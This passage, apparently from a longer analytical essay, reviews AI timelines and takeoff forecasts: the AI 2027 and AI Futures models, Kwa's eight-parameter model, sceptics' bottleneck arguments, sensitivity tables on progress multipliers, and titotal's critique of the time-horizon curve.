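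The other two faults concern how the multiplier rises between the present and the superhuman coder. The old method made it grow exponentially, as in the takeoff simulation, so a multiplier going from 1 to 5 would already be 2.2 halfway there. In the new model it rises later. About half of this difference came from a bug in the old code, and the other half from the team's choice of an optimistic method.

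Most of the five-year delay came from correcting the forecast's structure, so the April 2025 date had been too early even on the evidence of the time. New evidence played a small part. The largest empirical change, slower-than-expected growth in time horizons at an 80% success rate, accounts for 0.6 of the five years. The project adds that this measure ignores a strong result at the 50% rate by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5.

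The five-year delay also depends on which old forecast is the starting point. If time horizons had grown only exponentially, the old method would have given September 2028 and the delay would be 3.25 years. In April 2025, Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was already 2030, because he distrusted the model and added time for unknown errors. He did the same with the new model, and his median for the Automated Coder was about 1.5 years later than the model's. The authors' own forecasts therefore changed less than their model's did.

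### Kwa's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Kwa objected that one of them, which governs whether horizons grow faster than exponentially, could by itself move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he drops time horizons and keeps eight parameters. Two equations make up the model:

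S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

The first equation gives S′, the rate at which software efficiency S improves. L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating half the tasks has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, and automating 99% has the same effect as multiplying it by 100. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute, respectively, increase S′, and β sets how quickly research gets harder.

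The second equation gives the automated share. C × S is effective compute, and E is the level at which AI can do half of the tasks. The symbol σ stands for an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it, and v sets how quickly the share climbs along it. Kwa draws the uncertain inputs at random from these ranges, which he calls educated guesses:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Share of AI research tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
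| Growth in software efficiency in January 2026 | fivefold a year |
| Gain in efficiency that takes automation from 50% to 73% | 4.5-fold to 67-fold |
| Labour's share in the combined returns to labour and compute | 12% to 35% |
| Combined returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty exponent, β | 0.3 to 1 |

He also assumes that the research staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year, and that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that.

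The median date for 99% automation is late 2032, although Kwa gives mid-2032 elsewhere in the same note. He assumes that AI never takes over the last few tasks, that doing one task well can't make up for doing another badly, and that capabilities grow no faster than exponentially unless the inputs do, all of which push the date later. His equation also implies that unlimited compute would bring unlimited progress even with a fixed staff, which pushes the date earlier. Lifland considers this implication implausible. Kwa doubts that it is so implausible, and argues that the ratio of labour to compute changes too little over the period to affect the result much.

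Kwa's feedback loop is much weaker than AI 2027's. His starting range amounts to a labour force 1.33 to 2 times as large as without AI, but this speeds up research by less, because labour counts for only a small part of research output. On his exponents, with compute held fixed, the progress multiplier in January 2026 would be between 1.03 and 1.27, compared with AI 2027's 1.5 for early 2026. Even at 99% automation it would be between about 1.6 and 5, which is no more than AI 2027 expected from a superhuman coder.

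The simulations nevertheless show research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, and most of that increase comes from hardware. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, the assumed growth in compute multiplies output more than a hundredfold, while hiring and automation together contribute a factor of roughly ten. The date of 99% automation also depends more on existing trends than on feedback. By his figures, effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year in early 2026 (5 × 2.6). If it kept that pace, the midpoint values would give 99% automation in late 2031.

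Kwa concludes that any reasonable timelines model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. His model doesn't support so strong a conclusion. He drew his guesses from other timelines models and from asking around, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes his model as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so the agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation. Every run also assumes that the S-shaped curve is right. He wanted to test the model on earlier years, but AI automated too little research before 2025 for that to be useful. The note does show that very powerful AI by the mid-2030s doesn't depend on a steep feedback loop, provided that compute and software keep growing as he assumes. It doesn't cover how fast progress would be after full automation, since Kwa left out the superhuman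 taste that drives takeoff in the AI Futures Model.

### How the authors' forecasts have moved

Several newspapers reported the AI Futures Model as a large retreat from 2027. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that these reports compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. Some also mistook Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's. The change between medians is smaller. The table shows the date by which each author thought there was an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the project now defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

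| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The April 2026 figures come from subtracting 1.5 years, the amount by which the project said both medians had moved. Lifland had lengthened his forecast in mid-2025 because of corrections to the old timelines model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He lengthened it again that autumn because of early results from the new model.

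In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had revised its time horizon measurements, and newly tested models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. The authors had estimated that horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5.

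Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four-month doubling time, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months, so his judgement of one model accounts for a good part of his shift. The team also pointed to the rapid growth in sales of coding agents, and to company researchers who were standing by their predictions of early automation.

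In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the method more than the dates. It no longer relied only on time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full coding automation. Its preferred measure became coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the update extrapolates the excess over 1.

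Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, an excess over 1 that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028. The present uplift is uncertain. Kokotajlo considered a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low, and a survey of Anthropic employees whose answers averaged 4. Starting from 1.2 would delay the Automated Coder by about a year.

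The team also fitted a curve from AI capabilities to the leading company's revenue, and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. The uplift, revenue and horizon methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. This agreement deserves limited weight because each author guessed the inputs to all three methods. The team acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, and Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift calculation before choosing his inputs for it.

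Two changes to the takeoff part of the model worked in opposite directions. The AI Futures Project had previously left out the time needed to train a new model with a better algorithm, and correcting this made very fast takeoffs less likely. But an unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research, a new organisation, suggested that AI's research taste was improving faster than expected. Lifland raised his estimate of the rate of improvement from 2.1 to 2.3 in the model's units, and his estimate of how much better the best researcher's taste is than the median one's from 3.7 times to 4 times. Those changes would lower *b* from 1.2 to about 1.07 if everything else stayed at the December medians. Kokotajlo already used a rate of 3, which would put *b* below 1, where the feedback loop accelerates instead of fading.

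From August on, the team also made clear that its dates assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention or voluntary pause. Some of the earlier forecasts had left this vague. Because of this assumption, the new forecasts wouldn't necessarily be wrong if events happened later than predicted.

A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) remarked that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not drawn closer together, even though Kokotajlo's median for AGI was now less than 2.5 years away. Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". If new evidence were settling the question, two people who work in the same office and use the same model should be converging.

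### The November 2026 revision

In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues) reported that all its authors, including Kokotajlo, now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

A METR report on Anthropic prompted the change. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into an AI speed-up of about 1.7 times, which is roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). By their estimate, that is five months ahead of AI 2027.

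Outsiders can't check the estimate because most of the evidence behind it isn't public. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and the company redacted the most important data as proprietary. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. METR measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, which may improve faster than research as a whole. The estimate's lower end of 1.3 would leave Anthropic short of AI 2027's figures.

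If the estimate is right, it weakens the case for the largest part of the five-year delay, the roughly two years that the authors added in December 2025 because they had come to think AI would give little help before full coding automation. Diminishing returns still apply, so part of that correction stands, but the help seems to have arrived sooner than the revised model allowed. METR's figure is much weaker evidence about *b*, because it covers a period in which humans still direct the research, whereas *b* describes what happens once they no longer do. A company could progress twice as fast under human direction and still slow down afterwards.

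In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the new forecasts moved in the right direction but went too far. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said that without a slowdown he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also argued that people should have revised their forecasts months earlier because of what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal pace.

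The superhuman AI researcher is now an easier milestone than in the original scenario, so the 2027 date is not a return to that scenario's forecast. Lifland and colleagues define the milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. A company could reach that point with a multiplier well below AI 2027's 25.

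## The case that bottlenecks keep the loop weak

Many sceptics of a fast takeoff expect AI to become extremely capable and to help AI researchers a great deal, but they disagree with AI 2027 about what limits the pace. They think better AI also requires chips, experimental results, data and money, and that AI researchers can't produce enough of these by thinking harder. On this view, progress would stay fast without accelerating steeply.

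Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett gave the economic version of this view in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an early 2025 essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. They expect AI eventually to outperform humans at nearly all economically valuable work, and they think economic growth could become ten times faster or more. But they expect this to happen over years or decades as AI does ordinary jobs across the economy, and they expect AI to improve mostly through growth in compute.

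### Research as a source of growth

Erdil and Barnett start from the small share of past growth that came from research. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute 0.2 percentage points of that to private R&D and, by a rougher estimate, another 0.2 to public R&D, about a fifth in total. About half came from capital deepening (more machines and buildings per worker). Better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

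By one estimate, doubling the labour used throughout the economy would raise output by about 50%, while doubling R&D would raise it by less than 10%. A company whose AI could do any job would therefore create more value by using it for ordinary work than for research. Much of the benefit of research also goes to other firms, which further reduces a company's incentive to use AI for research.

This is a good argument about where AI's economic value will come from, but it has little bearing on how fast AI will improve. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that most of the value may eventually come from work other than research, but reply that research could still produce huge capabilities quickly. Research also matters far more in AI than in the average industry, since Erdil and Barnett themselves estimate that AI software improves three- to fourfold a year.

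The point about incentives looks weaker than it did in 2025. The editor's introduction to *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), a sceptical essay by the futurist Ramez Naam, quotes a second-hand report of remarks by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. According to that report, Brown said that building AI that can do AI research was the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of building models that sell.

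### Experiments as the scarce input

Erdil and Barnett's argument about experiments challenges AI 2027 more directly. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that if researchers' effort were the only input, a software-only loop would have about an even chance of continuing to accelerate. Erdil and Barnett think researchers also need data from experiments. Among the software fields they compared, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each at three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show how far extra research effort could replace them.

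Economists measure how easily one input can stand in for another with the elasticity of substitution. Enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other if the elasticity is above 1, but the scarce input eventually sets a limit if it is below 1. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they borrowed Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. They argue that at this value, a software-only acceleration would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

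A standard formula shows how strict that limit is. Suppose labour and experiment compute count equally at the start, compute stays fixed, and labour grows by a factor of L. With an elasticity of σ, research speeds up by a factor of

(½ × L^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½)^(σ/(σ − 1))

If the elasticity of substitution is 0.7, fifty times as much labour makes research 3.4 times faster, and unlimited labour makes it only 5 times faster. At 0.9 the limit is about 500 times, and at 1 or above there is no limit. Extra labour alone therefore couldn't produce AI 2027's multiplier of 250 at 0.7, but it could at 0.9, and we can't tell from a figure for factories which value is closer for AI research.

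Erdil and Barnett also point out that scientists have already automated parts of their work with software libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools, and that no explosion of progress followed. This is weak evidence, because both sides expect partial automation to have modest effects while people still do the rest. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that all their evidence here is low quality and that the elasticity could be 1 or higher, but they still think a software-only acceleration is unlikely by default.

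Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise the argument as a claim that *r*, the returns to research effort, is near or below 1 once experiments and data are taken into account. They agree that these inputs matter but expect *r* to stay well above 1, largely because of their own estimate of 4, which they based on guesses. Eth and Davidson used historical data and also found that software gains probably outpace the research effort they require. However, they measured effort by the number of human researchers, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from growing compute.

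### How broad a researcher's skills must be

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI could take over research long before it takes over other work. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for 6 of the 14 tasks that a US government survey lists for medical scientists, and for only one of the five most important. They then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations in a similar way. Many of the tasks required physical presence or long, complicated work on a computer. An AI with all those abilities could also do most routine jobs, so they expect widespread automation to come first.

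Medical scientists are a poor model for AI researchers, who run their experiments on computers and don't handle toxic materials. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI research to be among the first jobs AI takes over, because it requires little physical skill and companies have plenty of data on it and a strong incentive to automate it. They also note that coding has been one of the easiest jobs to automate so far. But the argument doesn't depend entirely on laboratory work. AI researchers also coordinate with colleagues and manage projects that last for months, and an AI that could do both might well be able to replace many office workers.

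### GATE

Epoch AI made similar assumptions in GATE, its economic model of automation. In Davidson's framework, better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and they improve the software further. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, investment drives software progress in GATE instead, so software improves when the world spends more of its output on research. In GATE, AI has to make the economy richer before it can pay for faster progress.

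GATE produces a slower takeoff than Davidson's model, but that isn't evidence against a loop inside one company, because GATE leaves out the direct link that would drive such a loop. Epoch AI doesn't claim that GATE predicts well near or after full automation.

GATE's default settings also cap software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level, compared with a trillion times in Davidson's model. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider GATE's cap far too low. If software efficiency grew three- to fourfold a year, it would reach the cap in about seven or eight years. The 100- to 1,000-fold acceleration Davidson expected could still fit under the cap if it began soon enough, so the missing link probably matters more than the cap.

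### Lossy self-improvement

AI researcher Nathan Lambert bases his doubts on how companies build models. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that a runaway loop requires three things. Models must be able to improve their successors, each generation must bring bigger gains than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it grows. He accepts that models are becoming central to AI development, but expects friction to undermine all three.

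Agents do well when they have a single number to improve, such as a model's error on a test. Lambert objects that a lower error doesn't reliably make a model more useful, and that the best researchers are valuable because they can make many ideas work together. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a finished product, he estimates that over 90% of the challenge is gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without damaging the model elsewhere. He compares today's excitement to that about AutoML, a field that tried to automate model design while he was a doctoral student, but it never changed his job.

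Lambert also expects each added agent to contribute less. Similar models propose similar solutions, so extra copies increasingly repeat each other's work, and somebody has to direct them. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 tasks a day. Lambert thinks AI managers will soon have the same problem. The pace of research would then depend on the intuition of the best few researchers and the time their experiments take. A smaller obstacle is that company leaders will still decide who gets the compute.

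*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 post on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel arguing the opposite. Patel says that wherever AI could check its answers and practise thousands of times, it went from worse than most humans to better than the best within a few years. He thinks AI research offers the same kind of practice, and he expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work per week as a human one.

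Patel's comparison seems sound for tasks with a quick, clear score. It is less convincing for choosing a research direction, where it may take months and a lot of compute to learn whether the choice was right. His factor of 50 also measures labour, not progress, and at the manufacturing elasticity it would make research only 3.4 times faster.

AI 2027 also allows for copies that share blind spots, so it differs from Lambert on how much is lost to repetition, and he gives no figures. His forecast that progress will look more linear than exponential is also hard to test, because the shape of the curve depends on the measure. By an Epoch AI rule of thumb that Naam uses, every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, correspond to about a doubling of the time horizon. Linear progress on the index would therefore appear as exponential growth in time horizons.

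### How much stronger the loop would have to be

In September 2026, Naam argued that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to eventually improve itself without human help, but thinks diminishing returns would keep it from running away unless someone makes a major conceptual breakthrough. He also expects superhuman AI in areas such as formal mathematics, where a computer can generate unlimited practice problems and check every answer. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

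His chart of the loop's strength uses a model from the Elasticity Institute, a group of economists and AI researchers. The institute's own paper suggests a much smaller gap. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues calculated that progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the Epoch index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual gain at about 9% since coding agents came out. Over five points, or about one doubling of the time horizon, 15% per point compounds to a doubling of research productivity and 9% to an increase of about 50%. On these figures, the loop is more than half as strong as it would need to be for progress to accelerate by itself.

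The two estimates probably differ so much because nobody has good data on how much AI helps research. Cunningham and colleagues started from reports of how much faster engineers work with AI, which may overstate the effect on research as a whole. Naam relies heavily on OpenAI's internal data, in which the research tasks AI completes without help are mostly short. Cunningham and colleagues stress that their data and model are very uncertain, but they find that the return to better AI has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

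A weak loop today also isn't strong evidence that a fully automated one would be weak. While humans still do part of the work, their part slows down the rest, and AI 2027 expects the largest gains once AI does all of it. Cunningham and colleagues identify bottlenecks that could weaken the loop later, including shortages of data and of compute for training models, running them and testing ideas. Their model also allows for something like Lambert's worry, that AI could get rapidly better at optimising research benchmarks without getting better at most other things.

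Naam's other evidence was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which weakens Naam's point but is far from a runaway loop. The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, so outsiders can't easily compare it with the public trend. Noahpinion also describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress takes more research spending than the last. These findings could both be true, since a company can speed up for a while by spending more.

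### Does better taste get around the bottleneck?

Critics often express the bottleneck argument through Amdahl's law. Lambert applies it to agents working in parallel, and others apply it to tasks such as collecting data from people. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI-generated data to ease the shortage of human data, but their main reply is that AI can choose better experiments. They argue that if the experiments are N times as valuable, the progress multiplier is N times as high.

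The formula for labour and compute provides a test of this reply. When experiments are the scarce input, learning twice as much from each one doubles the limit, just as doubling compute would. At the manufacturing elasticity of 0.7, the limit for researchers with today's taste is 5. AI 2027's survey and its rule of counting half the gap imply that the best researcher's taste is worth about 1.8 times the present average (the square root of 3.25). The superintelligent AI researcher has about 10 times the taste of the best human.

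| Research taste | Highest possible multiplier at 0.7 | AI 2027's multiplier at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Present staff | 5 | 5 |
| Best human researcher | 9 | 25 |
| Ten times the best human | 90 | 250 |

So the reply works if taste improves as much as AI 2027 assumes. Even with the sceptics' borrowed elasticity, the last two steps to superintelligence would take about 1.3 years, compared with just under half a year in AI 2027's calculation. But if taste stopped at the level of the best human, the multiplier could never exceed 9. The two steps, which AI 2027 assumes would take 19 and 95 years of human-only research, would then take nearly 13 years in total on fixed hardware. These figures depend on AI 2027's guesses about how much research each step needs, and on the assumption that labour and compute count equally at the start, so only the contrast between them is informative.

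There is little evidence that taste can go so far beyond the human range. Some researchers Forethought interviewed expected little benefit from planning experiments better. Lambert thinks AI research has a very high ceiling, but expects models to stall on it because the range of possible experiments is too wide and the goal too vague. An AI would also need experimental results to learn which experiments are worth running, so a shortage of compute could slow the improvement of its taste. However, the AI Futures Project concluded in August 2026, based on an unpublished evaluation, that taste was improving faster than it had expected.

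### What each side would have to concede

If experiments are as hard to replace as Erdil and Barnett suspect, AI 2027 would have to assume that huge numbers of AI researchers add little by themselves. Nearly all gains beyond a multiplier of about 5 would have to come from better research taste, and without large gains in taste the takeoff would proceed at the pace of chip supply. The AI 2027 team already conceded part of this in its December 2025 model. The scenario could keep its early automation of AI research, which Kwa's model also projects with only a weak feedback loop.

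Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that AI models keep getting better with the same amount of compute. This shows that software progress is real, but companies' experiment compute was growing at the same time, so it doesn't show that progress would continue without that growth. They would have much better evidence if a company's software kept improving at least as fast while its experiment compute stayed flat.

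If such evidence appeared, Erdil and Barnett would have to give up both their estimate of *r* and their expectation that several waves of automation will disrupt the labour market, and change public opinion, before AI transforms science or the economy. If thought can largely replace experiments, one company could go from automated coding to superintelligence on chips it already owns, while most people's jobs had barely changed. GATE's assumption that faster software progress has to wait for new investment would also be wrong for the period that matters most. Lambert would have to accept that thousands of similar agents can find enough useful work for one another.

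## Which assumptions move the dates

Sceptics and the AI 2027 team disagree about nearly every number in the loop, but only some of those numbers have much effect on the dates. If AI 2027's final multiplier were eight times too high, superintelligence would arrive less than three months later. But if one guess about how long human researchers would need to improve an AI were half the true figure, the delay could be about a year and a half.

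### Which multipliers matter

The takeoff formula uses only the time humans alone would take to cross each gap and the multiplier at its start and end, so it is easy to rerun with other values. The table starts from Kokotajlo and Lifland's published medians and changes only the multipliers. In the rows with a cap, the multiplier follows its published path until it reaches the cap, then stays there. All times are in years.

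| Multipliers | Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published (5, 25, 250, 2,000) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| All halved | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Capped at 250 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Capped at 100 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Capped at 25 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
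| Capped at 5 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 19.0 | 23.6 |

The highest multipliers have little effect on the dates. Capping the multiplier at 1,000 would lengthen the takeoff by about three days, which supports what AI 2027 says, that the story would go much the same way if the multiplier levelled off there. At a constant multiplier of 250, 95 years of human research would take about four and a half months, so a higher multiplier could save at most that much time.

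The middle of the range matters far more. The takeoff lasts about a year if the multiplier can reach 250 and five years if it stops at 25, and most of the extra time comes from the last gap. The elasticity borrowed from manufacturing implies a cap of 5 for researchers with today's taste, which gives a takeoff of nearly 24 years. That figure is not a forecast, because the formula keeps the company's chips fixed, and a real company would buy more long before then.

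The multiplier of 25 deserves the most scrutiny. Halving it alone adds 3.7 months to the takeoff, compared with 2.7 months for halving the 5, 2.1 months for the 250, and about two weeks for the 2,000. The 25 has the largest effect because it sets the pace both at the end of the first gap and at the start of the second.

An error in the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier also carries over to the later multipliers, which increases its influence on the length of the takeoff. If this multiplier were 8, and the two later ones kept their ratios to it, the takeoff would last about two years. If it were 100, the takeoff would last a little over four months. The stated uncertainty in this one estimate therefore allows for both a takeoff that governments could barely react to and one that spans two annual budgets.

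### How much research remains

Human-only time has a simpler effect, since a gap that needs twice as much research takes twice as long to cross. But the forecast's rule links the gaps, so an error in one guess carries over to the others and grows.

The guess is that getting from an AI as good as the company's median researcher to one as good as its best would take 5 years of human research. Raising it to 10 years triples the next gap, which lengthens that step from 0.3 years to 0.9. The same rule raises the last gap from about 80 years to 560. The table applies the rule across the published 80% range for this guess, keeping the first gap at 4 years and every multiplier at its published value.

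| Guess, median to best researcher | Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher, human-only | Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence, human-only | Whole takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 0.4 years |
| 5 years | 19 years | 80 years | 0.8 years |
| 10 years | 60 years | 560 years | 2.3 years |
| 25 years | 390 years | 18,000 years | 37 years |

If the 5-year guess is too high, the takeoff gets only a few months shorter, since the first gap still takes 0.4 years, but if it is too low, the takeoff can stretch to decades. Uncertainty about this number therefore makes the expected takeoff longer on average than the headline year, even if 5 years is the best single guess.

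The same compounding produces the forecast's upper limit of a million years for the last gap. That gap also depends on how far superintelligence lies beyond the superintelligent AI researcher, a distance the forecast puts at 1.5 times the previous jump in ability, with a range of 0.3 to 7.5. At 7.5 times, even the 5-year guess gives a gap of nearly 15,000 years, and a 25-year guess gives tens of billions of years.

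In a run where the gap is a million years of human research, better software on the existing chips never reaches superintelligence in practice, because even a 2,000-fold speed-up would leave at least five centuries of work. At the other end of the range, AI would do 2.4 years of human research in a few days. The published median for this step, about two months, therefore summarizes a range from days to never, and it is a poor guide to how long the step would take in any particular world.

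### Why the medians don't add up

A small example shows why the simulation's median takeoff is about three months longer than the sum of its three steps. Suppose a project has two stages, and each is equally likely to take 1, 3 or 10 months. The median for each stage is 3 months, so adding the medians gives 6. But the stages can combine in nine equally likely ways, and the median total is 11 months, because five of the nine combinations include at least one 10-month stage and so take at least 11 months.

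The forecast's median date is November 2027 for the superintelligent AI researcher and April 2028 for superintelligence. These dates are five months apart, although the median length of the step between them is two months. The gap between the median dates would be smaller if slow steps always occurred together, and in the simulation they partly do, because the lengths of the first two steps are correlated.

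### The years before the superhuman coder

The takeoff forecast assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. That date comes from a separate model, which uses the multiplier differently. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) first estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, remained before the superhuman coder. They then used the multiplier to shorten that total to account for AI's help along the way.

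AI 2027's timelines forecast estimated the remaining progress to a superhuman coder in two ways. One method extended METR's time-horizon trend to the length that a superhuman coder was expected to need. The other, which Lifland preferred, started from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. It then added a separate estimate for each difficulty the tasks leave out, such as large codebases, vague instructions, and the need to work cheaply and fast.

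Lifland's median estimates for these difficulties add up to about 43 months at the 2024 pace, and FutureSearch's to about 75. They differed most on working without ready-made tests and other outside feedback, which Lifland thought would take 6 months and FutureSearch 18. This helps explain why the same method gave Lifland a median of 2028 and FutureSearch 2032.

To account for AI's help with research, Lifland raised the multiplier on software progress from about 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives, and Jurkovic raised it to 5.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland used 5 for the same milestone in the takeoff forecast. Because only the software half of progress speeds up, a multiplier of 8.5 makes overall AI progress 4.75 times as fast as in 2024.

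According to *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal, removing the research help provided by AI that still needs human colleagues from Lifland's preferred method moved the median four years later. The multipliers for this help are the weakest and least certain in the scenario. The superhuman multipliers, which attract most of the argument, apply later, during a takeoff that lasts about one year.

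Part of those four years came from a bug the team later found in its code. The team meant the multiplier's excess over 1 to grow exponentially from 0.1 to 7.5, which would have put the multiplier at 1.87 halfway to the superhuman coder. The code instead applied the growth to the whole multiplier, which gave 3.06. As a result, overall AI progress in the model was running at twice the 2024 pace by the halfway point instead of 1.4 times. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the error in December 2025 and estimated that it had made the median about nine months earlier.

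### titotal's critique

Six months before the authors explained the error, titotal noticed a sign of it. A formula for how AI speeds up research should also work when run backwards. The formula in the code implied that AI progress in 2022 had run at only about 0.6 times its 2024 pace. But Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made software progress only 3% to 30% faster than it would have been without them. titotal blamed the equation, which allows the multiplier to fall below 1 in the past. In the version the authors had intended, the multiplier never falls below 1, which would have avoided the problem.

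titotal's main target was the shape of the time-horizon curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total time for all future doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The simulated time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user tested this by setting the initial horizon to 15 billionths of a second instead of 15 minutes. The simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for the superhuman coder, although the median date moved to 2035.

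This property also reduces the effect of disagreement about the goal. Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, 80 times Jurkovic's estimate of 1.5 months. That difference would separate their dates by more than two years if horizons kept doubling every 4.5 months, but it separates them by less than eight months on the accelerating curve. Both forecasters got a median of 2027 from the horizon method, and they probably agree in large part because of the curve.

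titotal accepted that a curve can be useful over a short period even if it eventually breaks down, but found little reason to choose this one. One of the authors' arguments was that the delay between training a model and releasing it had shrunk. titotal pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and the authors dropped the argument. To show how little the data settled, titotal drew six curves that could each claim to fit METR's measurements, provided that one accepts a plausible reason for ignoring some of the points.

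| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months) | Reaches Lifland's threshold (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's curve (10% shorter), with AI help | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady growth at the long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
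| Growth that levels off at about 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of these, and the range from mid-2026 to never was the point of the exercise. Mid-2026 has since passed without a superhuman coder, so the two fastest curves failed at the lower threshold. New models kept to the fast trend that began in 2024, so steady growth at the 2024–25 pace has held up better than either the accelerating curves or the slow long-run trend. That is a point in titotal's favour about the shape of the curve, though not about the pace, since the slowest extrapolations look too cautious as well.

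Another complaint was that Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores to predict when AI would match the best humans, but never used the result in the simulation. Each forecaster instead entered a range of dates by hand. Lifland explained that the fit had informed those dates, but Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the fit's 80% range. titotal also objected that Lifland and Jurkovic had to guess the highest possible score before fitting the curve.

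### The authors' reply

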